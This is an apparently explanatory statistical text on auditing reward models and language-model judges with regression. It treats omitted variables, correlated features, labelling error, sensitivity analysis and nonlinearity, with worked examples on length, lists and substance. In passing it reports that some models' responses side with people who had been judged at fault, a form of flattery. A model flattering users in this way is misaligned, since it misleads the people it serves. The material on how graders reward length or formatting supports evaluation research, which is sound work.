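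Here β adjusts for scale. A positive γ means that the judge rewards the feature more than people do, and a negative γ means that it rewards the feature less. The human score isn't directly observable, but solving the equation for it gives:

human score = (judge's score − γ₁ × feature 1 − γ₂ × feature 2 − …) / β

The researchers recover the judge's score from the probabilities it assigns to the possible ratings. They then estimate β and every γ by using ordered logistic regression to predict people's ratings from that score and the features.

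They applied this to six judges and two datasets: about 2,780 responses from BigGen Bench, which people had rated on a five-point scale, and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots. They started with 47 features, merged those that were closely correlated and standardised the results. After correcting for multiple tests, three features remained significant on Chatbot Arena:

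| Feature | γ, range across the six judges |
|---|---|
| Length | −2.05 to −0.54 |
| Creativity and engagement | −1.27 to −0.32 |
| Bold text | 0.25 to 0.77 |

By these estimates, all six judges gave less credit for length than people did. The same was true on BigGen Bench, where γ for length ranged from −0.83 to −0.39. This is surprising because AlpacaEval's developers found that judges favour long answers, and they correct the leaderboard's scores for it. Maia Polo and colleagues found that AlpacaEval's main judge, GPT-4 Turbo, also gave less credit for length than people did. They suggest that the conclusions differ because AlpacaEval's developers compared whole chatbots, while they themselves compared individual responses. For technical questions on Chatbot Arena, the differences between judges and people were not significant, though the sample was smaller.

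A negative γ can also appear when the judge and people reward length equally. Suppose a person and a judge both follow the equation of the running example, with the same weight of 0.2 on length, but each also reacts to things that the other ignores, so that their noise terms are independent. Their scores then correlate at 0.586. Regressing the person's score on the judge's score and length gives:

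person = 0.41 × judge + 0.33 L

Solving for the judge's score gives:

judge = 2.46 × person − 0.80 L

The judge's score is an imperfect guide to the person's, and length improves the prediction because it is related to what the person rewards. From the estimate of −0.80 for length's γ, the analyst would wrongly conclude that the judge undervalues length. Averaging repeated ratings from the judge would not help, since the judge's scores would still depend on things that the person ignores.

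The negative estimates for length and creativity could therefore be at least partly due to people liking these features and the judges' scores predicting people's ratings imperfectly. The positive estimate for bold text is harder to explain this way, unless people penalise bold text when the other features are equal. Maia Polo and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it is vulnerable to misspecification and missing features.

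Regressing the person's and the judge's scores separately on the same features avoids this problem. In the example, length would have the same coefficient in both regressions. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses logistic regression, with length held constant, to compare people and judges on features that a sparse autoencoder learned from pairs of responses. It reports how much having more of a feature raises a response's predicted chance of winning a comparison. For directly fulfilling a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing, this advantage was about four percentage points smaller with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge than with people. Other judges were closer to people.

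### What recurs and what depends on the grader

The sizes of the coefficients cannot be compared across these studies because their units differ. SEAL reports points of reward per yes/no label, the PRISM study reports rating points per standard deviation, and the study of the simulated users reports standard deviations of reward. The signs can be compared, although the studies define some features differently.

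| Feature | People in PRISM | Reward model in SEAL | Judge in the advice settings | Judge in Political QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Lower | Slightly lower before training, higher after | Lower | Lower |
| Cautious phrases | No clear difference | Not labelled | Lower | Lower |
| Lists or other formatting | Higher | Not labelled | Lower in Action Advice, no clear difference in Therapy Talk | Slightly higher |

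Most of these graders gave refusals lower scores, except the reward model trained on Anthropic's pairs, some of which begin with requests for harmful content. Among those pairs, refusals made up 4.8% of both preferred and rejected responses, so annotators did not favour refusals overall. They probably preferred them for harmful requests and rejected them for harmless ones. The model's refusal coefficient of 0.61 averages over both kinds of prompt, so it could hide incorrect scoring of refusals on one of them.

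The effect of cautious phrases on the score depends more on whose satisfaction the score represents. PRISM participants were nearly indifferent to such phrases, whereas a language-model judge simulating someone who wants permission to drink penalised them heavily. The judge's instructions specified what the user wanted, so this difference doesn't show that language models penalise caution more than people do.

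The effect of formatting varies even within one study. In Action Advice, the judge gave lower rewards to structured answers, perhaps because they seem impersonal in a conversation about someone's life. In Political QA, the same judge gave them slightly higher rewards. A claim that a grader rewards lists therefore needs to specify the kind of prompt.

Length had a positive coefficient in people's ratings for both the opening prompts and the later turns, but the evidence about automatic graders is less consistent. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models rely too much on length for unfamiliar pairs, while Maia Polo and colleagues estimate that judges give length too little weight. The two studies examined different graders and measured different outcomes. To settle the question, researchers would need people, a reward model and a judge to score the same responses, and would need to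 fit the same equation to all three sets of scores.

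## Correlated features and missing variables

Correlation between features can cause two problems in a regression, and they have different remedies. If length and lists are correlated and both are in the equation, their coefficients are less precise but still right on average. The length coefficient is wrong if substance is correlated with length but missing from the equation, and a larger audit set won't correct it. People often dismiss a regression because its features are correlated, but this objection confuses the two problems.

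### When measured features overlap

To estimate the coefficient of length with lists held fixed, a regression can use only the variation in length that lists don't predict. The variance inflation factor measures what this costs:

variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − R squared)

The R squared in this formula comes from regressing the feature, not the score, on the other features. In the running example, length and lists have a correlation of 0.5, so lists predict a quarter of the variance in length. The variance of the length estimate is therefore 1 / 0.75 = 1.33 times what it would be if the two features were uncorrelated. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it rises only from 0.015 to 0.017.

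Many analysts drop features whose variance inflation factor exceeds some cut-off. Revel and colleagues used a cut-off of 5, which a feature exceeds if the other features predict more than 80% of its variance. A factor of 5 reduces the precision of a feature's coefficient as much as discarding four fifths of the data would. They had 160,800 pairs, and a fifth of that is about 32,000, so they had little to gain from dropping features.

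Dropping a feature also changes what the other coefficients mean. Suppose a grader rewards length with a weight of 0.2 and substance with a weight of 0.6, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. The factor is 5.3 for both, so an analyst following the rule would drop one of them. With both features and 3,000 independent comparisons, the length estimate would be close to 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.026. If the analyst dropped substance, the standard error would fall to about 0.012, but the estimate would be close to 0.74 because it would include part of the reward for substance.

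Including near-duplicate features together can hide the effect they share. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* discusses health studies that include several measures of social position, such as income and education, in one regression. It points out that each coefficient then covers only what is unique to its measure, and no coefficient covers what the measures share. Similarly, if an audit includes both a word count and a sentence count, each may have a small, uncertain coefficient even if the grader strongly rewards length. The sum of the two coefficients is estimated much more precisely. Compared with the variance of a single uncorrelated feature's coefficient, a correlation of 0.9 between the counts makes the variance of each coefficient 5.3 times as large, but the variance of their sum only 1.05 times as large. The analyst should therefore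 report the sum as the effect of length.

### When a relevant feature is missing

A short derivation shows how far a missing feature shifts the other coefficients. Write a, b and c for the true weights:

score = a L + b B + c Q + noise

Length and lists partly predict substance, so the analyst could in principle regress substance on them:

Q = d₁ L + d₂ B + rest

Substituting this into the first equation gives:

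score = (a + c d₁) L + (b + c d₂) B + (c × rest + noise)

The last bracket is uncorrelated with both length and lists, which is the condition that defines a least-squares fit. A regression that leaves out substance will therefore give a + c d₁ for length and b + c d₂ for lists. The bias in each coefficient is the missing feature's weight times its slope on that measured feature. *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) notes that statisticians call this Cochran's formula and economists call it the omitted-variable bias formula.

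In the running example, the correlations among the features determine the two slopes:

d₁ + 0.5 d₂ = 0.5

0.5 d₁ + d₂ = 0.3

The solution is d₁ = 0.467 and d₂ = 0.067, which accounts for both of the wrong coefficients in the fitted equation:

length: 0.48 = 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.467

lists: 0.14 = 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.067

The coefficient on lists is much less biased than the coefficient on length, even though lists have a correlation of 0.3 with substance. Responses with more lists tend to be longer, and among responses of equal length, those with more lists have hardly any more substance.

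The bias can also be negative. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to people who had described a conflict on Reddit and been judged at fault by other users. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. If a grader gives higher scores to such flattery and the analyst doesn't measure it, the length coefficient will be too low.

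The regression output doesn't show whether a feature is missing. The remainder is uncorrelated with length by construction, so plotting one against the other won't reveal a missing feature that is linearly related to length. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) makes the general point that data alone cannot refute the assumption that omitted-variable bias is zero. A larger sample doesn't help either, since it only narrows the interval around 0.48.

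An analyst who worries about correlated features may leave out the one that would remove the bias. Adding substance to the regression corrects the estimate of the length coefficient and also makes it more precise. Length's variance inflation factor rises from 1.33 to 1.63, but the unexplained variance falls from 0.683 to 0.414, so the coefficient's standard error drops from 0.017 to 0.015.

### When the missing feature is measured badly

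An analyst can rarely measure substance perfectly. Suppose a labeller's substance score equals true substance plus random error, and half of the score's variance is error. Adding this score to the equation lowers the length coefficient from 0.48 to 0.36, whereas adding true substance would lower it to 0.20. The table shows results for other amounts of error, with the score in the same units as true substance.

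| Share of label's variance that is error | Coefficient of label | Coefficient of length | Coefficient of lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| No label in the equation | – | 0.48 | 0.14 |

With one feature in the equation, random error in that feature multiplies its coefficient by the share of the feature's variance that is real. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) calls this share the classical attenuation factor. With several features, the factor is the share that is real among responses that match on the other features. Length and lists predict 25% of the variance in true substance and none of the error. Among responses with equal length and lists, true substance therefore has a variance of 0.747 and the error has a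 variance of 1, so 0.747 / 1.747, or 43%, of the label's variance is real. The label removes 43% of the bias, or 0.12 out of 0.28.

If the analyst knows how large the random errors are, for instance from repeated labelling, they can easily correct for them. The label lowered the length coefficient by 0.12, which is 43% of the reduction a perfect label would have produced. A perfect label would therefore have lowered the coefficient by 0.28, to 0.20.

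But a language model's errors are rarely purely random. Suppose the labeller makes no random errors but overrates long responses, so that label = Q + 0.3 L. Substituting Q = label − 0.3 L into the grader's equation gives a length coefficient of 0.20 − 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.02. Random errors make the length coefficient too high, while a labeller that favours long responses makes it too low, so an analyst can't tell which way the coefficient is off without checking the labels.

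### Correcting for labelling errors

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) warn that the choice of labelling model and prompt can introduce errors that carry through to later analyses. This can happen even when the labels are highly accurate. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression that used labels with 90% accuracy, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true coefficient only 40% of the time.

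Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, combines machine labels for all the texts with expert labels for a random sample. They developed it for regressions in which the label is the outcome. In an audit, the label is usually one of the explanatory features, a case Egami and Shin (2026) describe in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*.

The analyst first picks, say, 10% of the prompts at random and has experts label the substance of every response to them. The analyst samples whole prompts because the regression compares responses to the same prompt. The analyst then trains a model to predict the expert label from the machine labels, the other features and the score. Each response's prediction must come from a model that was not trained on that response.

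The last step is to fit the regression with a correction. Least squares looks for coefficients at which each feature, multiplied by the remainder, adds up to zero over the audit set. Write T(x) for what one response contributes to these sums if its substance is x. A response without an expert label contributes T(predicted). A response with one contributes:

T(predicted) + 10 × [T(expert) − T(predicted)]

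Each response had a one in ten chance of being in the expert sample, and the correction is multiplied by ten, so on average it replaces the prediction with the expert label. This works however bad the machine labels are, because the analyst controls which responses are sampled. Bad labels only make the confidence intervals wider. The analyst could also run the regression on the expert-labelled responses alone. That is also unbiased, but it wastes the information in the other responses.

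Rare features need a more careful sample. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a set of job postings in which 13% had the property of interest and the language model missed 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses, and the precision of the correction would depend on those 18. Experts can instead read more of the responses that are likely to contain a miss, because the sampling probabilities can be unequal as long as the analyst knows them.

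The correction cannot fix flaws in the experts' definition. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) reports a simulation in which an incomplete definition of the concept biased the results. Design-based supervised learning could not remove this bias even as the language model's errors approached zero. If experts count the points a response covers but don't check whether they are correct, the corrected regression will still omit correctness.

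Egami and Shin also propose a method that needs no expert labels, only three or more imperfect labels for each response. Suppose three models label whether each response answers the question, and every pair of models agrees on 82% of responses. If the models are equally accurate and err independently, each must be right 90% of the time, because two such models are both right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%. The full method estimates separate error rates for each model, lets them vary with things like text length, and uses them to correct the regression.

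The method relies on a weak assumption, that errors are independent among texts that match on the observed features. Several language models may treat the same false claim as true, and the method would then mistake their agreement for accuracy. Egami and Shin recommend using models from different families with different prompts, and they provide a test of the assumption for analysts with more than three labels. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) offers another correction for cases without expert labels, based on several measures that a language model produces from separate splits of the data. A modest sample of expert labels seems safer for an audit of substance, where shared mistakes are likely.

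### Judges, length and human ratings

A study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues shows what can happen when an analyst adds a measure of quality. Nine language models answered 596 prompts, and three trained people rated each answer on six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness. The same models then acted as judges. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether judges favour their own answers, but as a check they added length to the equation, measured relative to the other answers to the same prompt.

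The judges gave longer answers higher ratings, both overall and on each of the six qualities, but this association "effectively disappears" when the regression includes the average human rating. The simplest explanation is omitted-variable bias. If longer answers were better and the judges rated them higher for that reason, a regression without the human ratings would attribute to length what is mostly an effect of quality.

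However, human raters may like length too. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people and judges share any preferences for length or style. If people overrate long answers, holding their ratings fixed hides the same bias in the judges. The result then shows only that the judges did not reward length more than these people did, and the judges may still have rewarded it.

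This objection is hard to dismiss, partly because the human ratings were noisy. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 if raters always agree, averaged 0.28. If roughly that share of the variance in one person's ratings is real rather than noise, the share for an average of three people is 3 × 0.28 / (1 + 2 × 0.28), or 54%. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but mostly because nearly all the ratings were high, and a regression depends only on the differences between ratings. In the running example, a label with about this much random error left the length coefficient at 0.36, so noise in the ratings should have left some of the association with length here too.

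The other detail is a matter of algebra. Leaving aside the equation's other terms, the length coefficient is zero only if:

correlation of judge with length = correlation of judge with people × correlation of people with length

If the judge's and people's ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the association with length disappears completely only if length is twice as strongly correlated with people's ratings as with the judge's. The disappearance therefore suggests that length was more closely tied to people's ratings than to the judges'. This fits the estimates by Maia Polo and colleagues, whose judges gave less credit for length than people did. But the paper prints no length coefficients, and if the association was weak to begin with, the correlations may all have been too small to compare.

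The researchers also replaced the human ratings with the average rating from judges in another model family, and their estimates of self-preference hardly changed. This can't settle the question about length, because those judges may also favour length. A better reference would be a measure that doesn't depend on taste, such as the share of required points an answer covers. An experimenter could also lengthen an answer without adding content and see whether its score changes.

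### Controls that do harm

Since missing features cause bias, it is tempting to add every available control. But some controls remove part of the effect that the analyst wants to measure, and others create bias where there was none. Completeness, the share of the required points that a response covers, is a good test case. A chatbot may first settle on the points to make and then need more words to make more of them:

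completeness → length → score

completeness → score

Completeness is a confounder here, and the analyst should control for it. But perhaps something else, such as a limit on tokens, fixes the length first, and the chatbot fits in as many points as it can:

length → completeness → score

length → score

Now completeness is a mediator. Controlling for it removes the part of length's effect that comes from having room for more points.

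Both diagrams can produce the same data. If substance in the running example means completeness, the length coefficient is 0.48 when the regression leaves completeness out and 0.20 when it includes it, whichever diagram is true. Under the first diagram, the whole effect of length is 0.20, and 0.48 overstates it. Under the second, 0.48 is the whole effect with lists held fixed, and 0.20 is the part that doesn't pass through completeness.

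Many PRISM responses broke off because they reached a length limit, which fits the second diagram. Repeated samples from one chatbot with no length limit are probably closer to the first, and a mixed audit set will contain some of each.

The effect of padding is 0.20 under both diagrams. But a developer who wants to predict the effect of raising the token limit needs to know which diagram is correct, because that effect is 0.48 under the second and may be zero under the first.

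A control can also create a bias from nothing. Suppose length and substance are unrelated, and the grader rewards only substance, with a weight of 0.6. A regression on length alone would correctly give a coefficient of zero. The analyst, wanting to be careful, adds another model's overall quality label, which happens to reward length:

length → quality label ← substance → score

Suppose a grader's score equals 0.6 Q plus noise, where Q is the response's substance, and the human quality label equals Q + 0.5 L, where L is length. Then Q = label − 0.5 L, and the score equals 0.6 × label − 0.3 L plus noise. The length coefficient is −0.3, although the grader ignores length. Among responses with the same label, the longer ones have less substance, because length raised their label. A variable affected by two others is called a collider. Human ratings are colliders if people reward length, so adding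 them to the regression can push the length coefficient below its true value.

### One table, several kinds of effect

The right controls depend on which feature the question is about, so one regression usually can't answer the question for every feature. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* describes the "Table 2 fallacy" as the mistake of presenting all the coefficients of a regression in one table and reading each as a comparable effect. It traces the name to a 2013 article by Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland. The name refers to medical papers, which often print such coefficients in their second table.

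Suppose in the running example that substance affects length, length affects how many lists a response has, and substance also affects lists directly. All three affect the score. The table compares each feature's coefficient in the full regression with its total effect, which is the effect of changing the feature and letting everything downstream of it change too.

| Feature | Coefficient in the full regression | Total effect |
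|---|---|---|
| Substance | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Length | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Lists | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The coefficient for lists is a total effect because lists don't affect the score through any other feature. The coefficient for substance leaves out the reward that substance adds by making responses longer and more list-heavy. To get all three total effects, the analyst needs three regressions: one on substance alone, one on substance and length, and one on all three features. *Reflection on modern methods* notes that estimating the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model.

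*Toward New Directions in Human Biology* goes further and advises against interpreting the coefficients of confounders at all. That is sensible if a study has one feature of interest, such as length, and includes the rest only as controls, but most audits of reward models list every feature side by side. In Revel and colleagues' audit, for example, the negative coefficient for coherence leaves out any reward that coherence earns by making a response more helpful.

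### Long responses without lists

Holding lists fixed means comparing long and short responses that have the same lists. Such comparisons may hardly exist. Suppose an audit set of 4,000 responses looks like this:

| | No list | List |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1,900 | 100 |
| Long | 40 | 1,960 |

The length coefficient is estimated by comparing 40 long responses with 1,900 short ones among those without a list, and 1,960 long responses with 100 short ones among those with a list. The estimate therefore depends largely on the 40 long responses without a list and the 100 short responses with one. These 140 responses may be unusual in other ways too. For example, the 40 long responses without lists might be stories, which a grader may score quite differently from advice.

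The variance inflation factor in this table is 7.4, high enough that the analyst would notice the problem. But the factor is an average over the whole audit set, so it can be low even when one part of the set has a gap. If lists are common in some short responses and absent from others, but every response over 800 words has one, the factor could be as low as 1.33. The equation would still predict a score for a 1,000-word response without a list, but only by assuming that length has the same effect with and without lists. The standard error wouldn't reflect the risk that this assumption is wrong. Lamparth and colleagues assume only that no feature duplicates a combination of the others, which guarantees that the coefficients exist but not that the audit set contains the comparisons they describe.

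The analyst should tabulate the features against each other, preferably within prompts, and read the responses in the sparse cells. If those cells are nearly empty, the analyst should limit the conclusions to the kinds of response that occur in the data. An auditor of a reward model can do better by generating the missing responses, for example by asking a chatbot for long answers without lists, and scoring them.

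### How strong would a missing feature have to be?

An analyst who can't measure substance can still calculate how strong a missing feature would have to be to change the conclusion. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) rewrites the omitted-variable formula for this purpose, and *sensemakr* (Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett) describes software that does the calculation. The analyst has to assume two values for the missing feature, F and S. Lists leave some of the variance in length unexplained, and F is the share of that remainder that the missing feature explains. S is the share it explains of the variance in the score that length and lists leave unexplained.

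size of bias = √[S × F / (1 − F)] × (standard deviation of leftover score / standard deviation of leftover length)

In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.826 for the leftover score and 0.866 for the leftover length, so the ratio is 0.954. For substance, F = 0.18 and S = 0.39. The formula gives a bias of 0.28, which is the difference between 0.48 and 0.20.

In a real audit F and S are unknown. The robustness value is the value that would reduce the coefficient to zero if F and S were equal. Writing f for the coefficient divided by the ratio, which is 0.48 / 0.954 = 0.503 for length, the robustness value RV satisfies:

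RV² / (1 − RV) = f²

A missing feature would have to explain 39% of the leftover variance in both length and score to reduce the length coefficient to zero. If it explained less of one, it would have to explain more of the other, as *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) points out. Explaining 37% of both would be enough for the 95% interval to reach zero, and 22% would be enough to halve the coefficient.

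Cinelli and colleagues also recommend reporting an extreme scenario where the missing feature explains all the leftover variance in the score. That feature would then need to explain only 20% of the leftover variance in length. The calculations apply to several missing features acting together, including ones with curved effects, if F and S describe what the features explain jointly.

| Finding | Robustness value | Share of feature needed in the extreme scenario | Actual F and S of substance | True weight |
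|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, 0.48 | 39% | 20% | 18% and 39% | 0.20 |
| Lists, 0.14 | 14% | 2% | 0.4% and 39% | 0.10 |

The estimate for lists is closer to the truth than the estimate for length, because substance has almost no relation to lists once length is held fixed. The robustness value still makes the finding about lists look much more fragile, because it measures only how strong a missing feature would have to be to overturn the finding, not whether such a feature exists.

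Analysts often judge how strong a missing feature could plausibly be by comparing it with a measured one. A missing feature that is unrelated to lists, but as strongly linked as lists to both length and the score, could move the length coefficient by at most 0.14, to 0.34. A missing feature with both links twice as strong could reduce the length coefficient to zero. Cinelli and colleagues warn against putting the measured feature's own F and S into the bias formula, which would give a shift of only 0.08 here.

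The comparison can give false reassurance in an audit. An analyst who assumed that no missing variable was stronger than lists would conclude that length has a weight of at least 0.34, when its true weight is 0.20. The assumption fails because substance, which the grader is supposed to reward, is missing and matters far more to the score than lists do. In the terms of this comparison, the part of substance unrelated to lists is about half as strongly linked to length as lists are, but about 15 times as strongly linked to the score.

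*Challenges in Statistics* (2025) observes that sensitivity analysis usually requires direct judgements about how large the biases could plausibly be. In an audit, the analyst can replace much of this judgement with measurement. If experts score the substance of all the responses to 100 randomly chosen prompts, the analyst can estimate F and S from that sample.

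## When a straight-line model is wrong or the data change

The simulated grader in the running example adds the same amount for each unit of length, whatever the prompt and however long the response already is. A real grader may stop rewarding length beyond a certain point, or reward lists in instructions and penalise them in conversation. The coefficients then depend on which responses are in the audit set, even if the analyst has measured every relevant feature.

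### What least squares estimates

Least squares always returns a line, whether or not the scores follow one. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, describe this line as the best linear approximation to the average score at each combination of feature values. They divide every score into three parts:

score = linear part + nonlinearity + noise

The residual, which is the difference between a response's actual score and the score the line predicts, has two parts. The first is nonlinearity, the gap between the line and the average score of responses with the same features. The second is noise, the gap between that average and the individual response's score.

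Buja and colleagues prove that the coefficients depend on how the features are distributed if and only if the true relationship is not linear. Two analysts can therefore audit the same reward model with the same features and get different coefficients, each correct for the data used. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) warns that the effect is larger with several features than with one.

Lamparth and colleagues apply the same idea to reward models. They define the linear reliance of a reward r on a list of features Φ as:

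g = (average of ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹ × (average of Φr)

Both averages are taken over the audit set. The first is a table with the average product of each pair of features, and the second lists the average product of each feature with the reward. If the features and scores are standardised, these averages are correlations. The formula then solves the same simultaneous equations that gave 0.48 for length and 0.14 for lists in the running example. With a single feature φ, it reduces to the average of φr divided by the average of φ².

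Both averages depend on the audit set, so g depends on it as well as on the reward model and the features. The name "reliance" is therefore a little misleading, since it sounds like a fixed property of the reward model. Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt can also change g, so Lamparth and colleagues provide a second version that such shifts don't affect.

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations — Part II*, argue that omitted-variable bias does not exist in a theory of association. In their view, equations differ only in which features they include, and none is the true one. In the running example, the length coefficient is 0.48 when substance is left out and 0.20 when it is included, and both would be correct answers to different questions. This is reasonable if the analyst only wants to describe the data, but a developer who wants to know how padding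 affects the score still needs the 0.20.

### A score that levels off

Suppose a grader adds one point per 100 tokens up to 300 tokens and nothing after that. Nothing else affects the score. The slope depends entirely on the lengths in the audit set:

| Lengths in the audit set, evenly spread | Slope per 100 tokens |
|---|---|
| 100 to 300 tokens | 1 |
| 100 to 500 tokens | 0.5 |
| 400 to 800 tokens | 0 |

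One analyst would report a strong length bias from these slopes, another a moderate one and the third none. The middle figure is the most misleading, because one extra token adds either 0.01 points or nothing, never the 0.005 that the slope implies. The line still has an R squared of 0.80, which most analysts would take to mean the equation is sound.

The first analyst's line fits perfectly, and no check on that analyst's responses could reveal that the score levels off. Buja and colleagues note that, in general, a line is more likely to look right over a narrow range. Extending the line beyond that range can give wrong predictions. The first analyst's equation predicts a score of 8 for an 800-token response that actually scores 3.

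Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found a similar curve in reward models they had trained on Anthropic's preference data. They fitted a small neural network to predict reward from length alone. The reward rose steadily with length among short responses, levelled off among longer ones, and in some cases fell slightly among the longest. They criticise earlier corrections for length bias that assume a straight line, such as subtracting a fixed amount per token.

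However, their curve does not isolate the effect of length. The network received no measure of substance, so the curve may level off partly because long answers stop adding useful content. The fit also compared responses to different prompts, which mixes prompt effects into the curve. Because the fit maximised the correlation between predicted and actual rewards, it determined the curve's shape but not its scale in reward points.

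Nonlinearity also affects the standard errors. If an analyst repeatedly draws small samples from the responses of 100 to 500 tokens, the slope will vary from sample to sample even though the score contains no noise, because some samples include more short responses than others. The usual formula for standard errors treats the nonlinearity as ordinary noise. Buja and colleagues illustrate the effect with data on homelessness in 505 districts of Los Angeles. For the share of industrial property, the standard error that allows for nonlinearity was 1.8 times the usual one, and the ratio of the coefficient to its standard error fell from 2.8 to 1.5. For median income, the usual standard error was too large. Clustered standard errors and the bootstrap over whole prompts both allow for nonlinearity, which is another reason to use them.

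### An effect that depends on the prompt

In an interaction, the effect of one feature depends on something else. Suppose a list raises the score of an answer by 0.6 for how-to questions and lowers it by 0.4 in casual conversation. If the audit set has equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the average effect is 0.1, but a fixed-effects regression can return 0.35.

The reason is that least squares gives some comparisons more weight than others. Buja and colleagues show that a slope is a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of responses. For two responses with scores s and s′ and feature values x and x′:

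slope of the pair = (s − s′) / (x − x′)

weight of the pair, before scaling = (x − x′)²

In a fixed-effects regression, both responses in each pair answer the same prompt. Pairs in which both responses have a list, or neither does, have zero weight. Suppose half of the how-to answers contain a list but only 9% of the conversational ones do. Two how-to answers then differ in whether they have a list about 50% of the time, and two conversational answers about 16% of the time. List use therefore varies about three times as much among the how-to answers, which get three quarters of the weight:

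(3 × 0.6 + 1 × (−0.4)) / 4 = 0.35

If list use instead varied three times as much in conversation, the coefficient would be −0.15. One analyst would then report that the grader rewards lists and the other that it penalises them, even though the grader scores lists the same way in both audit sets.

These weights make sense if the effect is the same for every prompt, since prompts with more variation then provide more information about it. If the effect differs, the weights reflect only how the responses happened to be written. With length, too, a prompt whose responses have a standard deviation of 200 tokens counts four times as much as one whose responses have a standard deviation of 100.

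An interaction is also hard to detect from R squared. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 within prompts, replacing the single coefficient of 0.35 with the two correct ones raises R squared by only about 0.03. The gain is small, even though the single coefficient has the wrong sign for half of the prompts, because lists account for very little of the variation in scores.

### Interactions in people's ratings

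Interactions of this kind appear in the PRISM ratings, where the length coefficient is higher for controversial topics and long prompts. Chen and colleagues let the coefficients of five features vary with the type of conversation and the length of the prompt. The table shows how much each coefficient changes, in rating points, with standard errors in brackets. The first column of numbers compares conversations about controversial topics with those that had no set subject.

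| Feature | Controversial topic | Prompt one standard deviation longer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.68 (0.41) | 1.38 (0.18) |
| Similarity to the prompt | −1.43 (0.39) | −0.25 (0.18) |
| Refusals and disclaimers | 1.18 (0.42) | −0.06 (0.19) |
| Caution phrases | 0.41 (0.42) | 0.49 (0.16) |
| Lists and headings | −0.54 (0.51) | 0.25 (0.18) |

The overall length coefficient was 5.56, so a change of 1.38 is about a quarter of it. The coefficient would be about 6.9 in an audit set whose prompts were all one standard deviation longer, and about 4.2 if they were all one standard deviation shorter. It was also 0.96 points higher (standard error 0.40) in conversations about the participant's values than in those without a set subject.

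Caution phrases are the closest real parallel to the invented example about lists. The interaction suggests that they were associated with ratings about half a point lower for short prompts and half a point higher for long ones. Their overall coefficient of 0.05, taken alone, would suggest that people ignored them. Someone who asks a detailed question about a medical problem may welcome a caveat that would annoy someone asking a quick one.

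Chen and colleagues added these tests after writing their analysis plan and treat them as exploratory. The table and the matching estimates for conversations about values contain 15 interactions. Four pass a Bonferroni correction for 15 tests: the table's two interactions for length, the one between similarity to the prompt and controversial topics, and the one between caution phrases and prompt length. The smaller penalty for refusals on controversial topics narrowly misses the corrected threshold.

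An interaction can also come from a missing feature. Long prompts usually ask for more, so a longer answer to a long prompt may be more likely to contain extra substance. The length coefficient would then rise with prompt length even if people valued length itself equally for all prompts. Without a measure of substance, we can't tell from the PRISM data whether this is the explanation or whether people really value length differently depending on the prompt.

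### Plotting the remainders

The first check is to plot the remainders, which statisticians call residuals, against each feature. If the line is right, they should scatter evenly around zero at every value of the feature. For the grader that levels off at 300 tokens, the line fitted to responses of 100 to 500 tokens is:

predicted score = 1 + 0.5 × (tokens / 100)

The remainder is −0.5 at 100 tokens, +0.5 at 300 and −0.5 at 500. Least squares always makes its correlation with length zero, but a plot of the remainder against length shows the peak in the middle.

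Prompt effects can hide this pattern. Suppose the fitted slope is again 0.5 and each prompt has two responses that differ by 100 tokens. A 200-token response has a remainder of −0.25 if the other response to its prompt has 300 tokens, and +0.25 if the other has 100. Over many prompts, these remainders average to zero, so the plot looks flat at 200 tokens even though the true slope there is 1.

A check from the second paper by Buja and colleagues avoids the problem by examining the coefficient directly. The analyst fits the equation nine times, each time giving the most weight to responses near a different value of the feature, from low to high. In an audit with prompt effects, the analyst can weight whole prompts by the average length of their responses. If the equation has the right form, the nine coefficients will be about the same. In the Los Angeles data, the share of minority residents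 had a small and uncertain coefficient overall, but the weighted fits showed a negative relationship with homelessness in districts where the share was low and a positive one where it was high.

Plots don't make the published equation harder to read, because they don't change it. But they can miss problems. Buja and colleagues warn that when an equation has many features, the residuals tend to look the way the model assumes even if the assumption is false.

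### Adding curves and interactions

If the plots show a curve, the analyst can add terms to the equation. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that "linear" refers to the coefficients, so a linear regression can include logarithms, squares or products of features. The analyst should transform the raw feature before subtracting the prompt means. Subtracting first would give a 200-token response and a 700-token response the same value if each were 50 tokens longer than the average for its prompt.

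The logarithm of length is the easiest to interpret, since the score changes by 0.69 times the coefficient each time length doubles. But a logarithm never levels off completely. For the grader in the example, using it raises R squared from 0.80 to 0.92, yet the fitted curve still rises by 0.72 points between 300 and 500 tokens, where the true score doesn't change.

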